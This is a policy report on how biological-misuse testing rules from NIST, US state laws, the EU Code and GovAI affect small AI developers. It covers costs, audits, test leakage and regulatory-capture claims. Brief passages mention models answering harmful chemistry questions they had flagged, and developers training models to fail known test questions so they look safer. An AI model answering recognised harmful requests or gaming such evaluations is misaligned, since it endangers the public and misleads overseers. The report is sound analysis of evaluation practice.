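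The AI Alliance, a coalition founded by IBM and Meta that promotes open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The change that most obviously fits the coalition's aims concerns open models. NIST says it made this change so that developers of open models could apply the guidelines proportionately. In the second consultation, the Institute for Security and Technology submitted material from its reports on openness and on why companies fail to comply with rules, but did not make a case about the cost to small firms.

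Detail and flexibility can both lower costs for a small developer. A ready-made list of attackers reduces the cost of designing an assessment, and permission to skip a detailed threat profile reduces the cost of carrying it out. The effect of thresholds is less clear. If NIST set a threshold, a start-up would not have to argue about how safe is safe enough, but a strict threshold might require it to pay for safeguards it would otherwise have judged unnecessary. Without a NIST threshold, a firm can set a lenient limit and hope that nobody challenges it.

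### A draft without a successor

As of December 2026, NIST has most likely neither finalised its guidelines on managing misuse risk nor formally replaced them. The last event in Digital Policy Alert's timeline of both drafts, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, is the close of the second consultation on 15 March 2025. A March 2026 note at the top of *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) still treats the second draft as the current version.

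Politics may explain part of the delay. NIST wrote the guidelines under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and took its definition of a dual-use foundation model from that order. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft came out. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directed CAISI to develop guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*.

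CAISI has since worked much more on how to test than on which biological risks to test for. Its draft AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks for language models, was open for comment until 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". NIST's *New Report* describes a companion report, AI 800-3, on statistical models for benchmark results. Such documents could help a start-up run a question set properly and report the uncertainty in its score, as the comparison with another model requires.

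Published guidance helps less with writing the questions. The international network's guide of July 2026, published as Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), leaves out how to build an evaluation, how to interpret the results, and how to attack safeguards. NIST's draft AI 200-2 addresses the first gap with a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own assessments instead of relying on a one-size-fits-all test, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This only partly helps a small firm, because designing a tailored assessment costs more than using an existing one. NIST's open questions still include when one AI system can be trusted to grade another and how publishing a benchmark affects later testing.

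CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in autumn 2026. An executive order of 29 September had told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE, NIH, Biohub Sign Pact on Biology Super Intelligence*. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both legitimate and harmful uses. It is the first benchmark from CAISSI's partnership with Scale AI, a company that supplies AI data and tests. Scale ran about 30 leading models on it, and the best got roughly 67 percent right. Models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could be used for harm.

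Scale is withholding the test data, as the European Commission plans to do with its own tools, so a start-up can't download the test and check its own model. It would need Scale or CAISI to run the test, and a small company is unlikely to get priority. If CAISI builds biological tests the same way, small developers will get less from them than from an open question set.

On 24 November 2026 the centre published the draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST SP 2400-801, 2026), which is open for comment until 22 February. Small developers have more at stake in this draft than in the benchmark drafts. Guidance on how large an effect should cause concern, and on when one developer may rely on another's study, would save them the most.

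### The weight of voluntary advice

AI 800-1 creates no duty, but an injured person could cite it in a negligence claim as evidence of what reasonable care requires. Some state laws also point developers towards national standards. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* predicts that another nonbinding draft from the same agency, on AI and cybersecurity, could become a "de facto benchmark" for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs.

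The comparison is imperfect because the cybersecurity draft extends a NIST framework that companies already use widely, while AI 800-1 has never got past consultation. A defendant could point out that AI 800-1 is unfinished, that it takes its central definition from a revoked order, and that NIST says the practices may not suit every case and may vary with a developer's size.

The cost of each recommended step would probably matter as well. Some American courts use Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a company is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. For an attack that would cause $1 billion in damage, a $1,000 comparison of two models is worth running if it lowers the chance of the attack by more than one in a million, while a $1.9 million laboratory trial has to lower it by about one in 500. A small developer would therefore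 struggle to justify skipping the cheap tests, but would have a decent defence for not running a trial.

Following the guidelines creates some legal exposure. The 36 records include an internal summary of possible weaknesses in the firm's evaluations, safeguards and risk management. An honest summary is useful to engineers, but an injured person's lawyers could demand to see it. A firm that keeps one should also record how it addressed each weakness or why it did not.

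## Do state laws lead developers to shared methods?

Unlike NIST's draft, the laws of California, New York and Illinois are binding, and each requires large frontier developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they incorporate published standards. But none prescribes a biological test, so the laws lead companies to write similar documents that can rest on very different tests.

### What a framework must cover

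California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 list the same ten topics for a developer's framework to cover. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this a shared regulatory template. For biological weapons, the developer must describe how it sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it assesses models against them, and which safeguards it then applies. It must also describe how it reviews this work before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it uses outside parties to check the risk and the safeguards.

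The laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. The model must materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. One way is by "providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon. Information doesn't count if it is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

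This exclusion makes marginal risk part of the legal definition, but in a stricter form than some developers use. A company can point to a textbook that contains the same information as its model's answer, but not to a rival's chatbot, because that is also a foundation model. Developers therefore have some reason to compare their models with internet search and published literature, as uplift studies do.

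Each developer still chooses its own test. One company could set its threshold at a score on a public question set and another at a result from a laboratory trial with volunteers, and both could comply.

| Subject | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the framework duty | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Thresholds, assessment and safeguards | Describe the approach | Describe "in detail" how the company handles them | Describe the approach |
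| Biological test method | None prescribed | None prescribed | None prescribed |
| National and international standards | Describe how the framework incorporates them | Same | Same |
| Outside review | Describe how the company uses third parties | Same | Same, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Publication | Framework, and a report with each new model | Same | Same, with risk summaries in a machine-readable format |
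| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

The Governor of California (2025) announced that SB 53 requires companies to describe how they have incorporated national and international standards. The statute is looser and requires a company to describe how it "approaches" incorporating them. There is also little to incorporate on biology, because NIST's misuse guidelines are still a draft and Europe's harmonised standards don't exist yet. The laws also mention "industry-consensus best practices", which are the main source a company can draw on for now.

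The office that will run New York's RAISE Act, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can write rules to implement it and consider extra reporting or publication requirements, according to the New York State Legislature. It could ask developers for more detail about biological tests. Its authority to prescribe a test is more doubtful, because the added requirements mentioned in the Act all concern information.

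Incident reports are unlikely to teach developers much about biological testing. An incident is reportable only if a catastrophic risk has caused harm, except in cases of model deception, loss of control or stolen weights. If a company bans a user who was seeking help with a pathogen and nobody is hurt, it does not have to report the incident.

### Freedom to choose a method

A law that requires each developer to describe its own method still leaves each one to pay for designing it. The main saving comes from publication, because a company approaching the revenue threshold can read the frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and borrow their structure for free. But developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, and biological test details are an obvious candidate. The company would get the outline and perhaps the thresholds, but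 would still need the test questions.

Illinois and New York can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, which gives lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. For example, skipping an expert panel for a minor release breaks the law if the company promised a panel for every new model, but probably not if it promised only "testing proportionate to the risk." New York's requirement to describe matters "in detail" discourages vagueness, though nobody yet knows how strictly the state will apply it.

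Vague frameworks cost little to write, but they leave a company unsure whether its biological testing was good enough. The attorney general can act against a noncompliant document, but the statutes contain no measure of an adequate assessment. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the bill's findings, in which legislators say that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. A developer can publish everything the law requires and still have to persuade a court that it took due care.

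Frontier developers with too little revenue to need a framework still may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose the 60-person start-up trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and advertises that the model cannot help anyone make a weapon. Without tests, the start-up would struggle to show that the claim was reasonable. But it could avoid the problem by making no claim, so the rule does little to encourage testing. The penalty clauses for such statements in Illinois and New York also name only large frontier developers.

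### The Illinois audit

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the rules on frameworks and publication. Latham & Watkins notes that California and New York have no comparable requirement. The law firm Cooley sees the Illinois requirement as a shift from documents that developers write about themselves to outside verification (*Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

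The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff real power over the work. The auditor can see unredacted documents but doesn't have to repeat any biological test. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

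SB 315 requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Auditing standards cover matters such as evidence, independence and reporting, but not how much biological testing is enough. Suppose a framework requires the company to add safeguards if a panel of six experts decides that a model gives novices significant help. The auditor can check that the panel met and that the company acted on its decision. The auditor needs criteria from another source to judge whether six experts were enough or whether they saw the right evidence.

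Auditors will probably take those criteria from the EU Code, NIST's draft and the frameworks of their first clients, which will all have more than $500 million in revenue. An audit firm also has a good commercial reason to use the same checklist for all its clients. If the checklist includes a laboratory trial because the early clients ran one, a later client may have to explain why it didn't. The statute doesn't require this, and an auditor could check only what each developer promised. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the safety community has about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise, so auditors may settle into early habits quickly.

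According to the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor needs experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety, but it doesn't need a biologist. An accountancy firm that brings in an AI safety specialist could qualify. This increases the supply of auditors and should hold down fees, but an auditor without biological knowledge is more likely to rely on a checklist.

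If the start-up's revenue passes $500 million during 2028, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029 and needs a framework at once. The audit duty starts 90 days later. An audit costing $500,000 would take at most 0.1 percent of its revenue. Illinois and New York also charge large developers a "pro rata" share of the cost of running each law, without defining the term. Equal shares would burden the smallest company in the group most, unlike shares based on revenue.

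### California's laws on auditors

California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to undergo audits, but in September 2026 the state enacted two laws about auditors. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 forbids anyone to offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law.

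*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires registered auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. They must list the standards they apply, such as those from NIST or the International Organization for Standardization, and describe what each audit did not cover. The agency must publish a statement that registration doesn't mean the state recommends the auditor.

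AB 1405 could raise prices in two ways. Auditors pay annual fees, which may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The agency put that cost at $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If fees covered $5 million and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 a year and pass most of it on to clients. The law also stops auditors from judging their own work, so a start-up that hired a biosecurity company to design its tests would need a second supplier, from a small pool of specialists, to audit them.

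SB 813 creates a more selective status, "independent verification organization", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing assessment methods. The same agency must publish criteria for designating them by 1 January 2028. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires each applicant to propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. The agency must also convene working groups, including engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, to help identify standards. Start-ups are among the groups that the agency consults "as appropriate", so they aren't guaranteed a place.

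Developers don't have to hire a designated organisation, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the framework voluntary. The legal benefit of hiring one is small. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the bill is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can show the audit to the court, and the injured person can argue that it missed the danger. The law doesn't make a company liable solely because it failed to meet one of the standards.

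Earlier versions offered much more. In March 2025 the bill would have given developers civil immunity for harms from models that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Another version, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises, would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later version would have had a state commission write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

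For a small developer, the presumption might have been worth more than any saving on test design, because one certificate would have removed much of the legal uncertainty. But developers would have chosen and paid their certifiers, who could then have competed by being lenient. State-written standards would have reduced that risk and spared each firm some design work, but they could also have set a baseline that was expensive to meet. The enacted law includes neither the presumption nor the state-written standards, so a company that buys an audit gets some evidence for a future lawsuit and perhaps a selling point with customers.

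### One assessment for several jurisdictions

For the biological assessment, Davis Wright Tremaine's idea of a common model fits the state laws better than the "emerging patchwork" that Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. A framework written in the detail that New York requires should also meet the requirements in California and Illinois. Companies can put the required summaries in a model card, the document developers usually publish with a new model, instead of writing a separate report for each state. Morrison Foerster advises developers to check whether their existing governance documents can meet some of the requirements.

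The EU Code is far more demanding, so the order in which a company does the work matters.

| Part of the assessment | EU Code | State laws | What a company can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm considered | Lower barriers to an attack, or greater harm from one | Expert-level help with a weapon that could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | EU scenarios, after a check against the state definition |
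| Risk levels | Measurable tiers based on the model's abilities | Thresholds that the developer chooses | EU tiers |
| Tests | "At least state-of-the-art" | No prescribed method | EU results; tests designed only for the states may be too weak for the EU |
| External evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | Disclosure of how far outsiders took part | EU evaluation, in summary |
| Framework | Unredacted copy to the AI Office | Public copy on the company's website | Most of the text, with redactions and any missing state topics |
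| Report on the model | Detailed report to the AI Office | Public summary | The findings, in a shorter document |
| Models used in-house | No separate quarterly summary | Summary to each state, normally every three months | Some findings, in a new document |
| Compliance audit | Internal checks | Yearly independent audit in Illinois | Company records; the audit is new work |
| Incidents | Reports to the AI Office | Reports to each state, with different deadlines | The facts, in separate reports |

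Developers can reuse the most expensive parts of an assessment across jurisdictions. The Future Society estimates that internal tests and external evaluators account for about three-quarters of the cost of assessing a model at 10^26 FLOP. A company that tests to the EU's standard pays for that work once and then adapts the paperwork for each state. If it starts with a light assessment for the American states, it may have to repeat its tests with better elicitation, qualified staff and external evaluators before it can sell in Europe.

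Large companies save the most, because only they need a framework in the three states. The 60-person start-up's EU assessment would be a good basis for an American framework if the company later grew.

Even if a developer reuses its work on the EU Code, none of the state laws treats compliance with the Code as compliance with its own rules. Illinois allows a federal alternative. The state's emergency management agency must designate any federal law, regulation or guidance that meets four conditions, and a developer that declares its intention to follow a designated text counts as complying with the Illinois act to the extent that it follows that text. California and New York have narrower provisions that cover only incident reports.

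The Illinois provision could give an official biological testing method legal value, much as the Commission's endorsement did for the EU Code. But the federal text must require independent audits and have incident-reporting standards at least as strict as the state's. NIST's voluntary draft doesn't require audits, so it couldn't qualify as it stands. The federal route also carries a risk. A company that declares its intention to follow the federal text and then falls short violates Illinois law, so voluntary NIST guidance would become binding on that company.

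### Federal attempts to override the states

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a Trump administration executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard". In April 2026, the law firm thought the New York and California laws could be prime targets. The White House's National Policy Framework for AI also calls for federal law to displace state rules, including those on AI development.

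An executive order can't repeal a state statute. The administration would need a court ruling or an act of Congress, and the states have kept legislating, with SB 315 in Illinois and the two laws on auditors in California.

For a developer close to the revenue threshold, the safest spending is on work that would still be useful if a state law were no longer in force. A sound biological assessment qualifies because the company may need it in Europe or in a negligence case. Paying early for an Illinois-style audit is riskier because the company's duty to have one, which is the main reason for the audit, might end before 2028.

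## How specific can published biological tests be?

A small developer saves the most from guidance that it can follow without designing any of the test itself. For biological misuse, that guidance would specify the questions or tasks, the model settings, the number of runs, the scoring rules, the people or models to compare with, and the score at which the developer must act. Official texts cover part of this list. NIST's draft on misuse risk describes attackers and scenarios, and its draft on automated benchmarks explains how to run a question set. None of the official texts discussed so far provides the biological questions or a score that separates an acceptable model from a dangerous one.

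A test's settings matter as much as its questions. NTI notes that changing the model's reasoning effort, its tools or the tester's resources can alter the score. Two start-ups that put the same virology questions to the same open model can therefore report different scores without either making a mistake. NTI's working group brings together evaluators from China, the EU, the UK and the US, who have developed their methods in parallel with little technical exchange.

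### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's October 2026 report on biological risk under the AI Act is meant to add detail where the Code of Practice is general. Besides the differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats, GovAI found that evaluations less consistently cover trusted access programmes, which give vetted users a less restricted version of the model. It also found that outsiders can see little of how developers respond to worrying biological findings. The report makes nine recommendations and names five priority areas.

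An earlier report, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026), covers only safeguards and makes seven recommendations. Neither report is official, and GovAI says its technical reports get extensive feedback but no formal peer review.

| GovAI's recommendation | Report | Likely effect on a small firm's work |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the risks of trusted access | October, priority | Adds tests, but only for a firm that offers such access |
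| Set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after launch | October, priority | Adds staff time |
| Report how well safeguards work and resist attack | October, priority | Adds tests |
| Link each capability threshold to a named response | October, priority | Adds some writing, then saves debate before each release |
| Report uplift in a standard format | October, priority | Saves paperwork |
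| Use shared safeguard benchmarks and standard reports on robustness (1 and 2) | June | Saves test design, adds test runs |
| Report on each major way of offering the model (3) | June | Adds tests for each version with different safeguards |
| Strengthen safeguards as uplift grows, and reassess them after new findings (4 and 5) | June | Adds reviews, but may justify lighter safeguards for a weaker model |
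| Offer vetted researchers access to stronger models, with extra oversight (6 and 7) | June | Adds checks on users, but may bring in customers |

Testing how well safeguards resist attack could add the most cost. If two skilled testers spend ten days trying to get past a model's filters, at $1,500 a day each, the test costs $30,000. A start-up that sells the model through its own app, a programming interface and a cloud company's platform, with different filters on each, would pay $90,000. It could avoid most of the extra cost by using the same filters everywhere.

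The savings depend mostly on others' work. A firm can report against a shared benchmark only if one exists, and a standard format saves little until the regulator accepts it. GovAI acknowledges that some of the October recommendations need further action by the AI Office, such as new guidance or a revised Code. A start-up that followed both reports today would therefore take on most of the extra work before getting most of the savings.

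GovAI's most useful idea for a small firm may be its least developed one, the "safeguard levels" sketched in the June report. These would combine results on filters, access controls and monitoring into one rating of whether the protection is adequate against a given type of attacker. With a finished scale, a start-up could look up the level it needed instead of hiring experts to defend its own choice. But GovAI presents the framework as preliminary, and somebody would still have to decide which level each model requires.

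### Hazard, leakage and obsolescence

The most specific guidance would include the test itself, but detailed test material can help an attacker. A good biological test asks for knowledge that competent laboratory work needs and that web searches don't easily provide. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks models' scores, describes the Virology Capabilities Test this way. An answer key would collect such knowledge in one place. Instructions for getting past a model's safeguards would help an attacker more directly.

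NTI applies this caution even to the specialists in its working group. They may discuss only lawfully public information and must not share exact prompts, methods of bypassing safeguards, or biological protocols. The group's guidance will therefore be too general for an attacker to use, and developers will have to write the test material themselves or obtain it elsewhere.

However, companies keep more secret about their tests than the hazard justifies. An attacker would learn almost nothing about how to make a weapon from the number of questions, the number of runs, the model's reasoning setting or the experts' average score. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed eight AI companies and found that the methods and results of many tests were very opaque, perhaps to limit hazardous information. Secrecy can also hide a weak test. A regulator could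 publish far more about procedure than the companies do without releasing any questions.

Leakage is a separate problem, and it affects harmless questions too. Once a test is on the internet, developers may collect it with other training data, and the model can then recall answers instead of working them out. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 40 percent of the questions but has memorised the answers to a random 30 percent. It will score about 58 percent (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4).

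In a test of dangerous abilities, memorised answers make a model look more dangerous than it is. A start-up might then pay for safeguards it doesn't need, or lose the Code's exemptions for a similarly safe or safer model. If it compared a model trained in 2026 with one from 2024 on questions that appeared in 2025, only the newer model could have memorised the answers. Leakage can also make a model look safer than it is, because a developer that has the questions can train its model to fail those and little else.

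Even a test that never leaks becomes obsolete when models saturate it, scoring so well that it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Epoch AI found that the publicly described biological benchmarks in the companies' latest reports had all saturated rapidly, including those designed to measure practical laboratory skill. It also found it hard to say what this implies for real risk, because the tests leave out many complications of laboratory work.

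According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical training. Tests of whether a model helps novices are no longer enough to clear these models, so Anthropic now asks whether they could replace or substantially speed up expert researchers. The newest automated test for this higher threshold that the reviewers know of dates from 28 May 2026, when Anthropic published its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic then assessed Mythos 5.1, a later model, without a newer automated test.

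A small developer behind the frontier can use older tests for longer, but perhaps only a little longer. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how models refuse dangerous biology requests, cites an Epoch AI analysis from May 2026 that put open models four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a start-up that keeps pace with the best open models can use a test for about four months after it stops working for the leaders.

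Official documents change much more slowly. The second draft of NIST's misuse guidelines is almost two years old, and the Code of Practice dates from July 2025. If a regulator put test questions in such a document, they would probably stay there long after they stopped being useful. It would be better to describe the method in the guidance and keep the questions in a separate library that specialists update.

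### The missing pass mark

Even guidance with perfect questions would need to specify what score is too high. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies set their own thresholds and often rely on private tests to check them. They tried to derive a common minimum that every company would have to meet and any company could exceed.

Their method multiplies the expected number of attacks per year, the chance that each one succeeds, and the harm from a successful attack. The harm that AI adds is the difference between the result with AI and the result without it. They then adjust this figure for how the developer releases the model. Access through a public online service counts as 1, access for vetted users counts as less than 1, and open weights can count as more than 1.

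Anterola and colleagues could apply the method to cyber-attacks, with a great deal of uncertainty. For biology, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support any number. In an invented example, one attack is attempted every ten years, and a successful one causes $10 billion of damage. If AI raises the chance of success from 1 percent to 2 percent, it adds $10 million of expected harm a year. If it raises the chance from 0.01 percent to 0.02 percent, it adds $100,000. AI doubles the chance in both cases, but the added expected harm differs by a factor of 100, and nobody has the data to tell which case is closer to the truth. A score on a question set doesn't resolve this, because its link to the chance of a successful attack is also unknown.

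A regulator can avoid some of this problem by setting a trigger for more testing instead of a pass mark for release. A trigger needs less evidence because a mistake usually leads to an unnecessary test or extra review, not directly to a dangerous product. The JRC, the European Commission's in-house research centre, recommends a tiered strategy that reserves the more rigorous and costly evaluations for some models, and proposes combining triggers based on a model's capabilities with safety benchmarks. If the AI Office adopted specific triggers, a start-up with a weak model could stop after the cheap tests without having to justify that decision from scratch.

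### Ways to share a test

Regulators and testers have three main ways to make tests more useful without putting every question online.

| Approach | Hazard and leakage | Obsolescence | What it saves a small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the method and hold back the questions | Low | The publisher has to keep replacing the questions | Planning, though the firm still needs questions or a tester who has them |
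| Share the tests with vetted firms | Grow with each firm that holds a copy | Same, but the firms can split the cost | Most of the test design, if the firm passes the vetting |
| Publish a standard report template | Very low | Slow | Part of the paperwork |

If a publisher holds back the questions, someone has to run the secret test on the developer's model, but a start-up may not want to hand over its weights, and the tester may not want to hand over the questions. CAISI has signed an agreement with OpenMined to research privacy-preserving evaluations, according to NIST's *Announcement*. OpenMined is a non-profit that builds software for secure computation between organisations. In principle, such software could let a developer take an official test without seeing the questions, but a small firm would also need the tester to schedule its test.

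A tester can also publish the scores. SecureBio keeps a public tracker of models' results on BioTIER, which measures whether a model refuses dangerous biology requests while still helping with legitimate ones. This comes close to the shared benchmark that GovAI wants. A company that adapts one of the listed models can check the original's score for free, though its own version may behave differently. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that scores change from one day to the next, so a score in a Model Report could be out of date before the AI Office reads it. SecureBio takes these changes as evidence that companies keep modifying their safeguards.

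Sharing tests with vetted firms already happens among the largest companies. TakeOverBench quotes Anthropic's statement that major laboratories share the Virology Capabilities Test through the Frontier Model Forum, and describes the test as closer to a common standard than the alternatives. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, report that SecureBio has also built several private benchmarks and licensed evaluations to multiple frontier laboratories.

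A licence could suit a small firm well. If ten companies split the $0.4 million that METR estimates the Virology Capabilities Test cost, each would pay $40,000, far less than the cost of writing an equivalent. But the known customers are frontier laboratories, and SecureBio would have to be sure that a 60-person company could keep the questions safe. Every new licensee also makes a leak more likely, which gives the owner a reason to limit how many there are. A regulator could help by checking small firms' security once, so that each test owner didn't have to.

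Report templates carry the least risk, and several organisations are writing them. For *STREAM*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies on a standard for reporting test results, starting with chemical and biological benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* proposes preliminary reporting tiers for biological evaluations, and NTI's working group plans its own template. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* suggests that every Model Report include a standard summary of the version tested, the testers' access, the elicitation methods, the statistical tests and the hazards assessed. Regulators elsewhere could then reuse the European results.

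A start-up that filled in a different form for each reader would lose much of the benefit. The forms will probably converge somewhat, though, because a few organisations do most of this work. Staff from GovAI, METR and SecureBio worked on STREAM, and GovAI and SecureBio also belong to the consortium that is shaping reporting procedures for the AI Office.

Templates have a more basic limit. NTI cautions that good reporting can reveal that two results differ because the testers used different systems or procedures, but cannot establish that two methods measure the same thing. Two start-ups could fill in the same template, one after a multiple-choice quiz and the other after a demanding agent test. A template can also raise costs, since a regulator who sees an empty box for expert comparison or repeated runs may ask why the firm did neither.

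### Who can use the commissioned tests

The consortium led by FAR.AI is building the most important new biological tests for European developers, but most developers will probably never see them because the European Commission is keeping them private. In its tender notice, the Commission describes the contractors' work as support for the AI Office's monitoring and evaluations. FAR.AI also names the AI Office as the recipient of its threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models.

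For its part of the contract, SecureBio will fit existing tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's framework and write custom tests for threats that these miss. It will also check quality, measure how human experts perform, and build the infrastructure to run the evaluations consistently. A developer may be able to license the existing tests from SecureBio, but the custom ones will stay with the regulator.

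Developers have a better chance of using the reference procedure and reporting template that the contract also covers. But the notice ties both to the evaluations the contractors develop, so the AI Office could treat them as instructions for its own staff. A start-up cannot count on them until the Commission publishes them.

The budget also limits how often the contractors can replace tests. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, another LessWrong post, gives the value of the CBRN lot as €1.8 million. Over three years, that is €600,000 a year for workshops, tests, red-teaming and regular briefings across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. METR's estimate for writing the LAB-Bench questions alone is higher than the value of the whole lot.

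SecureBio's American agreement is similar in purpose but looser in form. NIST awarded it on 14 August 2025 with a ceiling of $3 million, and had committed $331,800 by the time Federal Compass published *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*. It is a basic ordering agreement, which sets the terms under which an agency can later place orders, so the ceiling is a poor guide to what the government will spend. Signature Science (2025), a company with expertise in biological and chemical threats, announced an agreement with the same ceiling to develop benchmarks for CAISI.

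These tests will probably stay inside the government too. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISI will test those companies' models in classified environments. The companies may learn something about their own results, but a small developer outside these agreements gets neither the questions nor the results.

When official tests are private, the 60-person start-up could get a reassuring score on a public question set, launch, and then learn that its model had done badly on the AI Office's own test. A large laboratory faces the same risk but can afford to run several different tests before launch, which makes a surprise less likely. The AI Office could narrow this gap without releasing any questions by stating which public or licensed tests best predict the results of its private ones. It could also publish the expert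 scores that SecureBio is collecting. Those scores would help an attacker very little, and they would save each small firm from recruiting its own experts for comparison.

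## Is the baseline built around the largest laboratories?

Some critics of AI regulation believe that large laboratories want expensive safety rules because newcomers will struggle to afford them. The critics call this regulatory capture, which usually means that an industry has shaped the rules meant to control it.

In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Sacks repeated the claim in August 2026, after he had left the post. He compared a federal AI regulator to the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues of models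 waiting for testing and approval (Kahn, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, 2026).

*Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative in October 2026, predicted that onerous rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle". It appeared a month after Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for regulation to slow the leading developers. The article also questioned the independence of outside testers. METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

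The argument that the baseline is built around the largest laboratories is stronger without claims about motives, because the baseline can hurt small developers even if nobody intends it to. Guidance that describes the practices of the few experienced laboratories can make those practices the minimum for everyone. Outside testers design and price their services for the same laboratories, and the minimum rises each time a rich laboratory finds a better method.

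Critics often treat three separate claims as one: that the rules copy large laboratories' practice, that they cost small firms proportionally more, and that large laboratories sought them for that reason. A rule could copy Google's practice and still be cheap to follow, and the smallest companies could face the highest proportional costs from a rule that every company opposed.

### The definition of best practice

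The EU's Code of Practice gives the copying claim its best textual support. The glossary to its safety chapter, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, defines best practice as the methods "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as those that best assess and mitigate the risks at any given time. Under this definition, best practice depends on what the regulated companies accept, with no role for regulators, universities or biosecurity non-profits.

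The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", and it goes beyond best practice. This definition is broader because a university, a government institute, or a start-up with a clever test can also advance the state of the art. However, the companies with the most money and the strongest models will usually do so first.

The "at least state-of-the-art" standard applies to the choice of test, elicitation, the tests of safeguards, and the light benchmarks in the route for similarly safe models. The firm must also keep its Framework at that level and write a changelog for each update explaining what changed and why.

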